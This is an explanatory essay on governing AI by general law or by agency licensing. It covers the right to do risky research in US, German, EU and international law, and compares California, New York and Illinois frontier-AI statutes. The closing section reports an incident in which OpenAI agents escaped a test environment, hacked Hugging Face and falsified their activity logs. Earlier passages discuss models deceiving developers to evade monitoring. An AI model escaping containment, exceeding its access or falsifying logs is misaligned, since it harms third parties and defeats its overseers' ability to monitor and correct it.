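# Rule-of-law and administrative-agency models of AI regulation, and the right to do risky research

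## What is the difference between governing AI by general law and by agency permission?

The rule-of-law model and the agency model are two ways for a state to govern artificial intelligence that could cause serious harm. Under the rule-of-law model, a legislature writes and publishes general rules in advance, and courts enforce them against anyone who breaks them. Under the agency model, the legislature gives power to an executive body, whose officials decide case by case who may do what. A developer must therefore apply for permission and wait under the agency model, whereas under the rule-of-law model it can read the law and start work. Despite the "rule-of-law" label, agencies are also bound by law, because they get their powers from statutes and courts can hold them to those statutes.

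### The rule of law

The first model, governing AI by general law, draws on the ideal of the rule of law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) says the ideal's basic requirement is that people in authority use their power within a framework of established public norms rather than according to their own preferences. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about much of what else it requires, including whether officials may have any discretion, meaning freedom to choose among several lawful decisions.

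The Victorian constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey gave the classic English account of the rule of law in 1885. In *Formal and Substantive Conceptions of the Rule of Law*, the Oxford law professor Craig sets out the three things Dicey meant by it. Nobody should be made to suffer physically or lose property except for a distinct breach of law proved in the ordinary courts. Everyone, whatever their rank, answers to the same law in the same courts. And in England, rights such as personal liberty came from judges' decisions in particular cases, while other countries relied on a written constitution.

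Dicey's first principle poses a problem for any agency. A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, and a company that fails to get one has arguably suffered "in goods" although it has broken no law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on that reading, Dicey's principle would rule out discretionary regulation of commerce altogether. Few administrative lawyers would go that far now. Craig records the standard criticisms that Dicey underestimated how much discretionary power British officials already held in 1885 and how much a growing state legitimately needed.

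Hayek (1944) made the fullest argument against discretion in *The Road to Serfdom*, which opposed central planning and distinguished between "providing signposts and commanding people which road to take". Part of the argument is that only the people on the spot know the circumstances of their own time and place, and to use that knowledge they have to make plans, which requires predicting what the state will do. They can predict a state that follows fixed rules, but not one that weighs all the circumstances of the moment before each decision, so the more the state plans, the harder planning becomes for everyone else. A company preparing a training run that will last for months can read a statute before it starts, but it can't predict how an official will judge the finished model on its merits next spring.

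The rest of Hayek's case is moral. Legislators cannot play favourites if they cannot foresee whom a rule will help, but an official who knows exactly which firm will gain and which will lose has to take sides, even with good intentions. Giving the official legal authority does not solve this problem. Hayek wrote that if a statute allows a board to do as it pleases, everything the board does is legal, but none of it is subject to the rule of law.

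Hayek did not object in principle to building regulations or factory laws, provided that they were meant to last and that nobody used them to favour or harm particular people. By "privilege" he meant a right to produce or sell something that an authority reserves for people it chooses. A licence that every applicant can get by meeting the same published conditions looks more like the building code. The book's examples of planning also concern decisions such as how many pigs to raise or which coal mines to run, where officials have to rank one group's interests above another's. Whether a given model could help someone build a weapon is closer to a question of fact, so the argument about taking sides has less force there. The argument about prediction keeps most of its force, since nobody can write down in advance what the next model will be able to do.

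In the 1960s, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller turned the ideal of the rule of law into a checklist. He told the story of Rex, a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, and drew a requirement from each failure. To see how these requirements apply, suppose a legislature wants developers to report serious incidents with frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) and defines these models by a training compute threshold of, say, 10^26 operations.

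1. Rules should be general. The duty falls on every developer above the threshold, and the statute names no company.
2. Rules should be public. Developers can look up the threshold, which officials do not keep in an internal memo.
3. Rules should look forward. A statute passed in June does not punish a company for staying silent in March.
4. Rules should be clear. "Report within three days" passes; "behave responsibly" is doubtful.
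5. Rules should be consistent. No company faces one section that orders it to publish a report and another that makes publication a crime.
6. Rules should ask for what people can do. Nobody can prove that a model will never give a harmful answer, so the statute does not demand such proof.
7. Rules should be fairly stable. A threshold that moved every month would be useless to anyone planning a long training run.
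8. Officials should act as the rules declare. If the fine is for failing to report, a company that reported on time does not pay it.

Fuller held that a system that fails totally on any one of these does not deserve to be called a legal system (quoted in *Fuller on Law and Morality*, Pomona College course notes, 2024). Partial failure is far more common, and the list can be used to criticise it. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, used several items from the list to criticise the US order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. But Fuller wrote the list for government by enacted general rules. He also accepted that some public tasks call for other forms of government, including "managerial direction" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

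The Pomona College notes also object that a villain giving orders to henchmen would need to follow the same eight lessons. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher writing in 1977, accepted the point and built a theory on it. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, a quality that makes the tool work for good or bad ends. In his view, law must be able to guide people who want to plan their lives. Craig explains that Raz derived from this a list much like Fuller's, and added independent judges, access to the courts, and limits on the discretion of enforcement agencies so that it does not defeat the purpose of the rules.

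Raz concludes that the rule of law is only one virtue of a legal system, and that a state may give up some of it for another good, for instance where legislators cannot foresee enough to write detailed rules in advance. He also concludes that particular decisions are consistent with the rule of law so long as open, fairly stable general rules guide them. An AI licensing system can meet that condition or fall far short of it, depending on what the statute and the agency's own rules contain.

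### Agencies and the powers they hold

An agency is a public body, usually part of the executive, that a legislature sets up to do a specialised job. It has only the powers the legislature delegates to it. Typically, the legislature passes a framework statute that states a goal, names the agency and describes its powers, and the agency fills in the detail. For example, the US Congress decided that nobody may sell a new drug without proof that it is safe and effective, and left the Food and Drug Administration to decide what counts as proof and whether a given drug meets that standard.

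Deciding what counts as proof means making a general rule, which applies to every drug company from then on. When officials decide on one drug, they look at the evidence about one applicant and reach a result that binds that applicant, which American lawyers call adjudication. An agency often does both, which is one reason "agency" doesn't mean the same thing as "case-by-case decision".

American agencies usually make binding rules by notice-and-comment rulemaking, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a draft and invites comments from the public. It must consider those comments, and then it publishes a final rule with an explanation. The procedure often takes a year or more, and it lets companies, researchers and the public point out mistakes before the rule takes effect.

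An individual decision calls for other safeguards because one party stands to lose from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual ones for anyone facing a serious loss imposed by the government: a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the chance to challenge the evidence, and reasons that respond to the arguments. The safeguards a licence applicant can claim vary a good deal between statutes.

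Both procedures are subject to judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful. Judges ask whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave a rational explanation, not whether they would have made the same choice. Review is therefore weakest where a statute gives the agency the most freedom, and American courts have sometimes declined to review a decision at all because they found "no law to apply". Davis (1988) attacked that doctrine in *No Law to Apply*, arguing that agencies go wrong more often in using discretion than in finding facts or applying law, so judges who don't review discretion miss most of the errors.

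### Form and timing

Arguments about AI licensing often conflate two choices, even though every combination of them exists. The first is whether the state acts through a general rule or through a decision about a particular developer. The second is whether it intervenes before the act or penalises people afterwards.

| | Control before the act | Penalty or remedy after the act |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A general ban: a statute forbids everyone to train a model above a set size | A fine under a statute: any developer may release a model, and one that hides a serious incident pays |
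| Individual decision | A licence: officials decide whether this developer may train this model | A targeted order: officials tell one company to withdraw a model it has already released |

The ban belongs on the left, even though the state can punish only people who have already broken it, because training the model is itself the offence, whether or not any harm follows. The targeted order can also change position, because if officials issue it before the release, it works like the refusal of a licence that the company never had to apply for.

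Someone who objects to the licence may dislike either the wait for approval or the official's discretion to refuse it. A critic who dislikes the wait would object just as much if the agency had to approve every applicant who met a published test, as a driving examiner does. A critic who accepts the wait but dislikes the discretion should also worry about targeted orders, even though they come late. The general ban removes that discretion completely, but it is the harshest of the four for a researcher, who has nobody to ask for an exception.

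Timing matters most when the government regulates speech. A government act that forbids speech before publication is a prior restraint, and American courts start from a strong presumption against it. They are readier to allow punishment after publication, for libel for example, partly because the author has then been heard and the public can judge the words for itself, which it can't do if a censor blocks them.

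### A difference of degree

Statutes can be as open-ended as any agency's powers. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed is a standard, because someone has to decide later what was reasonable. Hayek thought one could write the history of the decline of the rule of law as the spread of words like "fair" and "reasonable" through legislation, because such words leave individual cases to the discretion of a judge or an authority. A statute that told AI developers to take "reasonable care" would fit the rule-of-law model if courts enforced it, but developers would have to guess what it required until the first judgments.

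*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes frontier AI regulation as a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a requirement to test for named dangers by a fixed protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but give less certainty. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and making the regime more rule-based as regulators learn. They acknowledge that this depends on assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that regulators still lack expertise, and that large developers can cope with uncertainty. The assumption about coping with uncertainty is plausible for a company with a legal department, but much less so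 for a university laboratory.

An agency can also limit its own discretion. It can publish a rule under which any developer that passes certain tests and keeps its models secure will get a licence within ninety days. American courts will generally hold the agency to that rule until it changes the rule by the proper procedure. Such an agency may be more predictable than a vague statute. This is only partly reassuring, because the same officials write the rule, apply it and can start the process of replacing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats rules that fill in the details of a programme enacted by legislators as relatively uncontroversial, but considers rules by which the executive enlarges its own power a problem for democracy and the rule of law.

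### Risky research in AI

Risky research is research that could itself cause serious harm, or whose results could help others cause it. In AI, the term covers at least four activities. The most obvious is training a more capable model, because nobody fully knows what a model can do until it exists. The second is testing for dangerous abilities. To learn whether a model can break into computers, testers have to get it to try, and others could use a good test as instructions for doing the same. The third is using AI to automate AI research, which could raise abilities faster than people can check them. The fourth is publishing methods or model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take them back. Nearly all of this work is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example,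 an attacker can use a test to find a system's weaknesses, and the system's owner can use the same test to find what to repair.

Inquiry, experiment and publication raise different questions because they differ in how they can harm people. Inquiry is reading, reasoning, calculating and asking questions, and it injures nobody by itself. An experiment acts on the world and can hurt people who never agreed to take part, as when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory. Publication passes on what someone has learned, and any harm usually comes from what a reader then chooses to do.

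AI fits imperfectly into the categories of inquiry, experiment and publication. A training run looks like inquiry because it consists of calculation, but it produces a system that can act. A safety test has the purpose of inquiry but uses the method of experiment. Source code is both text that a colleague can read and instructions that a computer can carry out. Releasing weights is a form of publication, but it distributes the model itself rather than a description of it. The categories still help identify what a given measure restricts. A licence requirement for large training runs restricts experiment but not theoretical work. A ban on releasing weights restricts publication and may not restrict training at all.

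## Is there a right to do risky research?

German, European and international law all recognise a right to do research and let the state limit it. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether such a right exists. How much the right protects researchers depends on the reasons a state may give for limiting it. A hypothetical case helps to compare these reasons. A laboratory wants to train an AI system more capable than any before it. Its staff have taken precautions, but they can't be sure the system will stay on the computers where they run it, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance that it gets out.

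### United States law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press but does not mention research. In 1967, in Keyishian v. Board of Regents, the Supreme Court struck down New York's loyalty rules for university teachers and called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment". But that case concerned teachers' opinions and associations, not experiments. Judges have since disagreed about whether academic freedom belongs to individual scholars or to their universities, and a company's laboratory would have difficulty claiming it on either view. Weinstein (2009), in *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science*, points out that the Supreme Court has never directly addressed a right to do research, and that there is little legal authority even on the right to communicate the results.

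The law professor John Robertson made the best-known argument for the right in *Scientist's Right to Research* (1978). He argued that the First Amendment must also protect the work that produces knowledge, because freedom to publish would be worth little if the government could stop people from finding anything out. On this view, the government may regulate methods that endanger people, but it may not stop research because it fears what researchers will learn. It could therefore require secure containment but not ban research into how capable systems work. This distinction is hard to apply to AI because one training run can raise both concerns. Officials may object to the method because they fear the system will escape, and to the knowledge because they fear the published results will teach others to build one.

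A narrower reading protects scientific publication but not research as such. Keane, in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, argues for a limited scope of this general kind. Even then, a research rule may have to pass a test that the Supreme Court set in 1968 for laws that regulate conduct but also burden expression. The law must serve a substantial interest that has nothing to do with suppressing ideas, and must burden speech no more than that interest requires. A containment rule would probably pass. (Code and model weights raise a further question, whether they are themselves speech, which American courts first faced over encryption software in the Bernstein case.)

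Weinstein suggests asking whether a restriction affects a fundamental individual right or mainly concerns general social welfare. A restriction on the imagined laboratory's training run would mostly concern social welfare, because the run endangers the public at large, and American courts usually defer to legislatures on such questions. An order forbidding one of the laboratory's scientists to criticise the government's safety policy would restrict a fundamental right, freedom of speech.

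Voters can also create a right that the courts have not recognised. Keane recounts that in November 2004 Californians approved Proposition 71, which put a right to conduct stem cell research into the state constitution and came with $3 billion of public money over ten years. The money mattered as much as the right, because the US Constitution does not require the government to fund an activity just because it must permit it. Similarly, a university group that cannot afford a large AI training run gains little from a right to do one.

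### Germany and the European Union

Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees the freedom of science, research and teaching. A separate clause allows ordinary statutes to limit freedom of speech, but no such clause covers research, so the legislature may restrict research only to protect something else the constitution protects, such as life, health or property.

The leading example for risky research is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010*. The German state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged the federal Genetic Engineering Act. The Act set up a public register of sites where people grew or released genetically modified organisms, required users to take precautions against their spread, and made users liable to neighbours whose crops they contaminated. The state's government argued that the threat of liability would make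 field trials much harder, perhaps impossible, for universities.

The judges agreed that the duty of precaution interfered with researchers' freedom to choose their questions and methods and to carry out their projects. They still upheld it, along with every other provision under challenge, after applying the test of proportionality. Under that test, a restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, be capable of advancing it, be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and impose a burden that is reasonable when weighed against the aim. The register required a scientist planning an authorised field trial to notify a federal office at least three working days beforehand, which the judges considered a light burden on research. The precautions were more burdensome, but they protected human life and health, other people's property and natural resources.

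In a press release, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), the court explained that altered organisms are difficult or impossible to contain once released and that science had not settled their long-term effects. The legislature therefore had "a particular duty of care" and broad discretion in fulfilling it. This reasoning would weaken the AI laboratory's case, because a system that had copied itself onto outside computers might be just as hard to recall, and a legislature would not have to wait for proof that it would cause harm before acting.

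But the Federal Constitutional Court also held that officials could demand only what was necessary and reasonable in the particular case. It noted that the Act did not require absolutely certain precautions, and that such a requirement could have amounted to a prohibition. If a statute required the laboratory to prove that its containment could never fail, the state would have to defend the statute as a ban.

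It is less clear how far a company could use Article 5(3). The judges said that it protects university experiments "in any event", but that it does not apply to rules aimed exclusively at commercial activity. *Freedom of Scientific Research and its Restrictions in German Constitutional Law* (2014) argues that the constitutional idea of science has an ethical element, the search for unbiased truth. A team studying why models deceive people would meet that description more easily than one tuning a product for release. A company would still have its rights to property and to practise an occupation, which the judges weighed in 2010.

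Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be "free of constraint" and that academic freedom be respected. However, Article 52 allows restrictions that have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate ways to serve a general interest or protect other people's rights. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law, so it would apply to an EU statute on AI but not to every national measure. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice relied on Article 13 when it ruled against a Hungarian law on foreign universities that had driven the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna. That case was about political control of a university, so it gives little indication of how the court would treat a dangerous experiment.

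### International law

The widest guarantee is in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. States that join it promise in Article 15(3) to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". China has ratified the treaty. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so it does not bind American legislators.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, explained Article 15 in *General comment No. 25* (2020). The comment is not binding, but it carries weight with courts and governments. It reads the freedom broadly, allowing researchers to set their own aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad, withdraw from projects on grounds of conscience and, in principle, publish their results. Any limit must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society and be compatible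 with the nature of the right. If several measures would work, the state must choose the least restrictive, and that measure's burdens should not outweigh its benefits. The Committee demands "a strict burden of justification" for limits on the content of research, as opposed to how people carry it out.

The Committee also endorses the precautionary principle, under which a state should act to avoid or reduce unacceptable harm even when the science is uncertain. Unacceptable harm includes threats to human life and serious harm that is in practice irreversible. The imagined training run could cause both. However, the Committee acknowledges that applying the principle to research itself is controversial, and insists that limits on research must still pass the ordinary test. It applies the principle more freely to the use of scientific results. This division between research and use works for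 a vaccine, which scientists study before doctors give it to the public, but less well for a training run that may produce a system able to act before anyone has decided to use it.

In disputed cases, the Committee wants the risks made public so that people can deliberate about whether to accept them. Its few paragraphs on AI cover discrimination, lost jobs, control of data and the need for global rules, but not containment.

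### The right to compute

Some American states have considered a different kind of protection, which covers computing resources instead of research. Montana was the first to enact it, in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Under the act, state restrictions on owning or lawfully using computational resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), a technology trade association's testimony in favour of a similar bill, describes this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law.

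Under the Act, "computational resources" covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, and a permit requirement counts as a restriction that must pass the test. A Montana licence for large training runs would therefore need a strong defence. Preventing mass casualties would surely count as a compelling interest, although the Act's own examples are more modest: fraud, harmful deepfakes, nuisance from data centres, and risk policies for critical infrastructure run by AI. The state would find it harder to show that the restriction was "demonstrably" needed, because in the case of the uncontained system, officials would have to do so while the size of the danger was still unknown. The German judges, by contrast, treated the same uncertainty as a reason for the legislature to take care.

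The Act binds only state and local government and does not change federal law. It protects only "lawful purposes", so people could dispute whether it still protects a purpose that a new statute makes unlawful. A later legislature can also amend or repeal it. Supporters have sometimes described the Act inaccurately. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, an article from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, says Montana requires a shutdown mechanism for AI, but legislators replaced that requirement with one for a risk management policy before they passed the bill.

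No other state appears to have followed Montana by December 2026. In New Hampshire, both chambers voted on a bill, HB 1124. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* urged legislators to make the state the second in the nation with such a law, but according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), the bill went to interim study and did not become law. The Mackinac Center listed further bills in Ohio and South Carolina early in the year. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for state legislators, sponsors many of these efforts. Its 2026 toolkit, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026), includes a model Right to Compute Act and warns that broad licensing regimes could keep new firms out and slow software development. Critics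 say such laws benefit large companies. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* objects that they would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI while big corporations race to build data centres.

### Moral arguments

The usual starting point is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, and he gave opinions more protection than actions. His principle would protect a laboratory that merely reached an unwelcome conclusion, but not one that might release a dangerous system, because that would put outsiders at risk without their consent. Mill let the state act against "a definite risk of damage" as well as actual damage, so the case for restricting the laboratory depends on whether a risk that nobody can estimate counts as definite. The laboratory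 would argue that speculation is not enough. Its neighbours could answer that it chose to run an experiment whose danger it couldn't measure, and that its ignorance should not count in its favour.

Mill also discussed how the state should treat goods with both innocent and criminal uses, such as poison. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, since that would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate purposes. He preferred that the seller record who bought it, how much and why. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be a register of large training runs. But a register works by helping the police find a poisoner afterwards, and it does little about an irreversible accident.

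Another argument rests on the value of knowledge to people other than the researcher. A discovery can benefit millions of people, including some not yet born, who will not be at the hearing when officials decide whether to allow the work. People also blame officials more readily for disasters than for discoveries that never happened. For the laboratory, this is a good argument for some version of the experiment, particularly if the staff would learn how to contain such systems, but it does not establish a right to run it however they like. Because the argument depends on consequences, it can also count against their experiment if the expected harm is larger than the benefit or if they could learn nearly as much from a smaller model.

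The philosopher Hans Jonas attacked the immunity of research more directly in a 1976 essay on freedom of inquiry and the public interest. Jonas argued that thought earned its freedom because thinking does nothing to anyone else. Science once stayed close to that ideal, and even its early experiments used small stand-ins for the real thing, safely inside a laboratory. Modern scientists learn by acting on the world, sometimes at full scale, as when physicists tested an atomic bomb by exploding one. In Jonas's view, people who carry out such experiments must answer for them as they would for any other act.

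Jonas's argument applies closely to the uncontained system, because the staff can learn what a powerful AI system does only by making it. Their research is therefore an act and loses the immunity of thought. This opens the laboratory to regulation but doesn't settle how strict the regulation should be, so the argument may prove less than opponents of the research want. Driving is also an act, and people are free to drive under rules. The argument also doesn't apply to a mathematician who works out on paper how such a system might behave.

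In *Cosa significa avere un diritto alla ricerca?*, the political theorist Mark Brown takes up a position he first set out with David Guston in 2009. They contrasted the liberal idea of a right, as protection against interference by society, with the republican idea of a right, as a claim to take part in society as a citizen. They chose the republican idea and defended a general right of free inquiry for every citizen, but denied that it covers all scientific research. They argued that a claim to a right to do a particular kind of research should open a public debate about that research's place in a democracy. Brown notes that even a valid right to research does not establish that any given project is worth pursuing.

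On this account, the laboratory would have to explain in public why it wants to train the system and what could go wrong. That seems reasonable when the public bears the risk, but a company may refuse to disclose plans that its competitors could use. A more serious worry is that people need rights most when the majority is against them. If protection depends on what research contributes to democracy, an unpopular scientist has to persuade the people who want to stop the work. Brown and Guston can reply that rights rarely survive for long without public support. That is historically true, but it is of little help to a scientist whose work the majority opposes.

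### What the state owes the researcher

None of these sources gives the imagined laboratory an unconditional right to start training, but most entitle it to a justification for any restriction. Under the German, European and international tests, the state must give its reason, and a general dislike of AI is not enough. It must also consider milder measures before harsher ones. If outside inspection of the containment, or training in stages with a test after each, would reduce the danger as much as a ban would, the state should choose one of those. If neither would, these tests allow a ban.

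The requirement that limits have a basis in law favours the rule-of-law model, since an agency cannot stop research without legal authority just because its officials are alarmed. Proportionality often favours the agency model. The German judges allowed lighter general duties for experimental releases than for approved crops partly because a release permit could set safety measures for the particular experiment and site, which a general approval could not. By the same reasoning, a statute that banned every training run above some size might be disproportionate because it would stop well-contained projects along with reckless ones, unless the legislature could show that officials had no reliable way to tell them apart.

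The right to a hearing also differs between the two models. American law has distinguished general rules from individual decisions since 1915, when the Supreme Court held, in a dispute over Denver property taxes, that people affected by a general rule have no constitutional right to an individual hearing. They are protected instead by their influence over the people who make the rule. When officials single out a few people based on facts specific to them, those people can usually claim a hearing, though in an emergency it may come after the order. A laboratory subject to a general ban would therefore have to lobby or sue. If an agency proposed to stop only that laboratory's training run, the laboratory could ask to see the evidence and try to show that its containment was better than officials believed.

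## How do general laws govern frontier AI developers?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a general law for developers of frontier models. All three require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. None requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. The European Union also relies on general duties, but it lets officials restrict a particular model. In November 2026, plaintiffs in California instead asked judges to apply much older laws to AI companies.

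### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company can cross the threshold by improving a model it already has. The act places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

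A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it prevents the theft of unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only in-house. It addresses catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that involves the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

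The company largely decides what its framework contains. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Whenever a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

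Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
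- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's records law and will see only an anonymised yearly summary, first due in January 2027. CalMatters (2025) reported that critics object to this and to a definition of catastrophic risk that leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

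Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A start-up that trains a frontier model must still publish its short report and disclose incidents, but it faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't. The Act protects employees who assess risks from retaliation if they report violations to the Attorney General.

### New York and Illinois

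New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act copy most of SB 53's definitions, including both thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July. The main differences are these:

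| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing duty 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
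| Statement that a large developer must file | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which contains names, addresses, owners and contact details. This filing duty resembles a licence, but the law gives officials no power to reject a developer because its model seems dangerous. It works much like the register of poison sales that Mill preferred to a doctor's certificate. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day.

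New York has also moved further towards the agency model. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) authorises the new office to make rules and to consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office can therefore require developers to disclose more without a new statute, but it cannot use this power to approve models. The law exempts academic research at accredited colleges.

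Illinois went furthest on verification. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the auditor examines whether the company substantially complied with the Act, which mostly means following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

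Congress could override all three laws, as the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue and offices in all three states plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in February 2028. The run is three times the compute threshold and the company's revenue is four times the revenue limit, so the company is a large frontier developer in each state. Before training starts, it must have published its framework and filed its statements in New York and Illinois. It does not have to describe the planned run to anyone or wait for a reply.

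In May, the company's testers find that the model can give expert-level help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Legislators wrote these laws partly to address this danger, but the discovery is not a critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer, so the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines do not apply. If the company uses the model internally and assesses the risks of doing so, it must send each state a summary of the assessment, normally every three months. It must also summarise its test results in the transparency report, but it may wait until it releases the model to publish that report.

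Whether the release is legal depends on the company's own framework. If the company releases such a model without safeguards that the framework requires for its release, it has broken the law, and each Attorney General can sue. If the framework leaves the decision to senior managers, they can approve the release. The company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of these three laws lets an official refuse the training run or the release.

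The Attorney General therefore has more to enforce against a company with strict, precise commitments than against one that promises little. In an early dispute, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was in compliance, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

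Legislators had considered stronger rules. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which CounselStack reproduces, required safeguards against unreasonable risk and prohibited the deployment of some dangerous models. The final act contains neither provision.

Defenders of disclosure say regulation should start with it. Brookings describes California's approach as building the evidence that future regulation will need without freezing a valuable technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, called SB 53 a good model for a national standard but said it was too soon to judge the month-old law's effects. The case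 for starting with disclosure is strongest for dangers that grow gradually and leave a record, because legislators can then tighten the law in time. It is weaker for the company in the example, because the public may get its first warning on the day the model is released to everyone.

### When the definitions miss the danger

A legislature cannot measure danger directly, so it regulates something easier to measure, such as training compute. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where such a stand-in stops serving the rule's purpose. If a second company finds a better method and produces an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the model falls below the threshold of 10^26 and the company has no duties under any of the three state laws. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold may also one day cover ordinary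 models that threaten nobody.

Revenue is also a poor proxy for risk, because a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. California's legislators anticipated both problems, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

State laws' definitions of an incident may not cover some serious attacks by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relied on Politico's reporting, the attack fell outside SB 53's rules and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) finds it "far from clear" whether the attack met the definitions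 in the three state laws.

The uncertainty comes from the fourth kind of incident. Nobody was killed or injured, which excludes two of the others, and the damage did not approach $1 billion. But the agents falsified parts of their activity logs, as Mission Local reported from an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. A lawyer could argue that this was deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, but would also have to show that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

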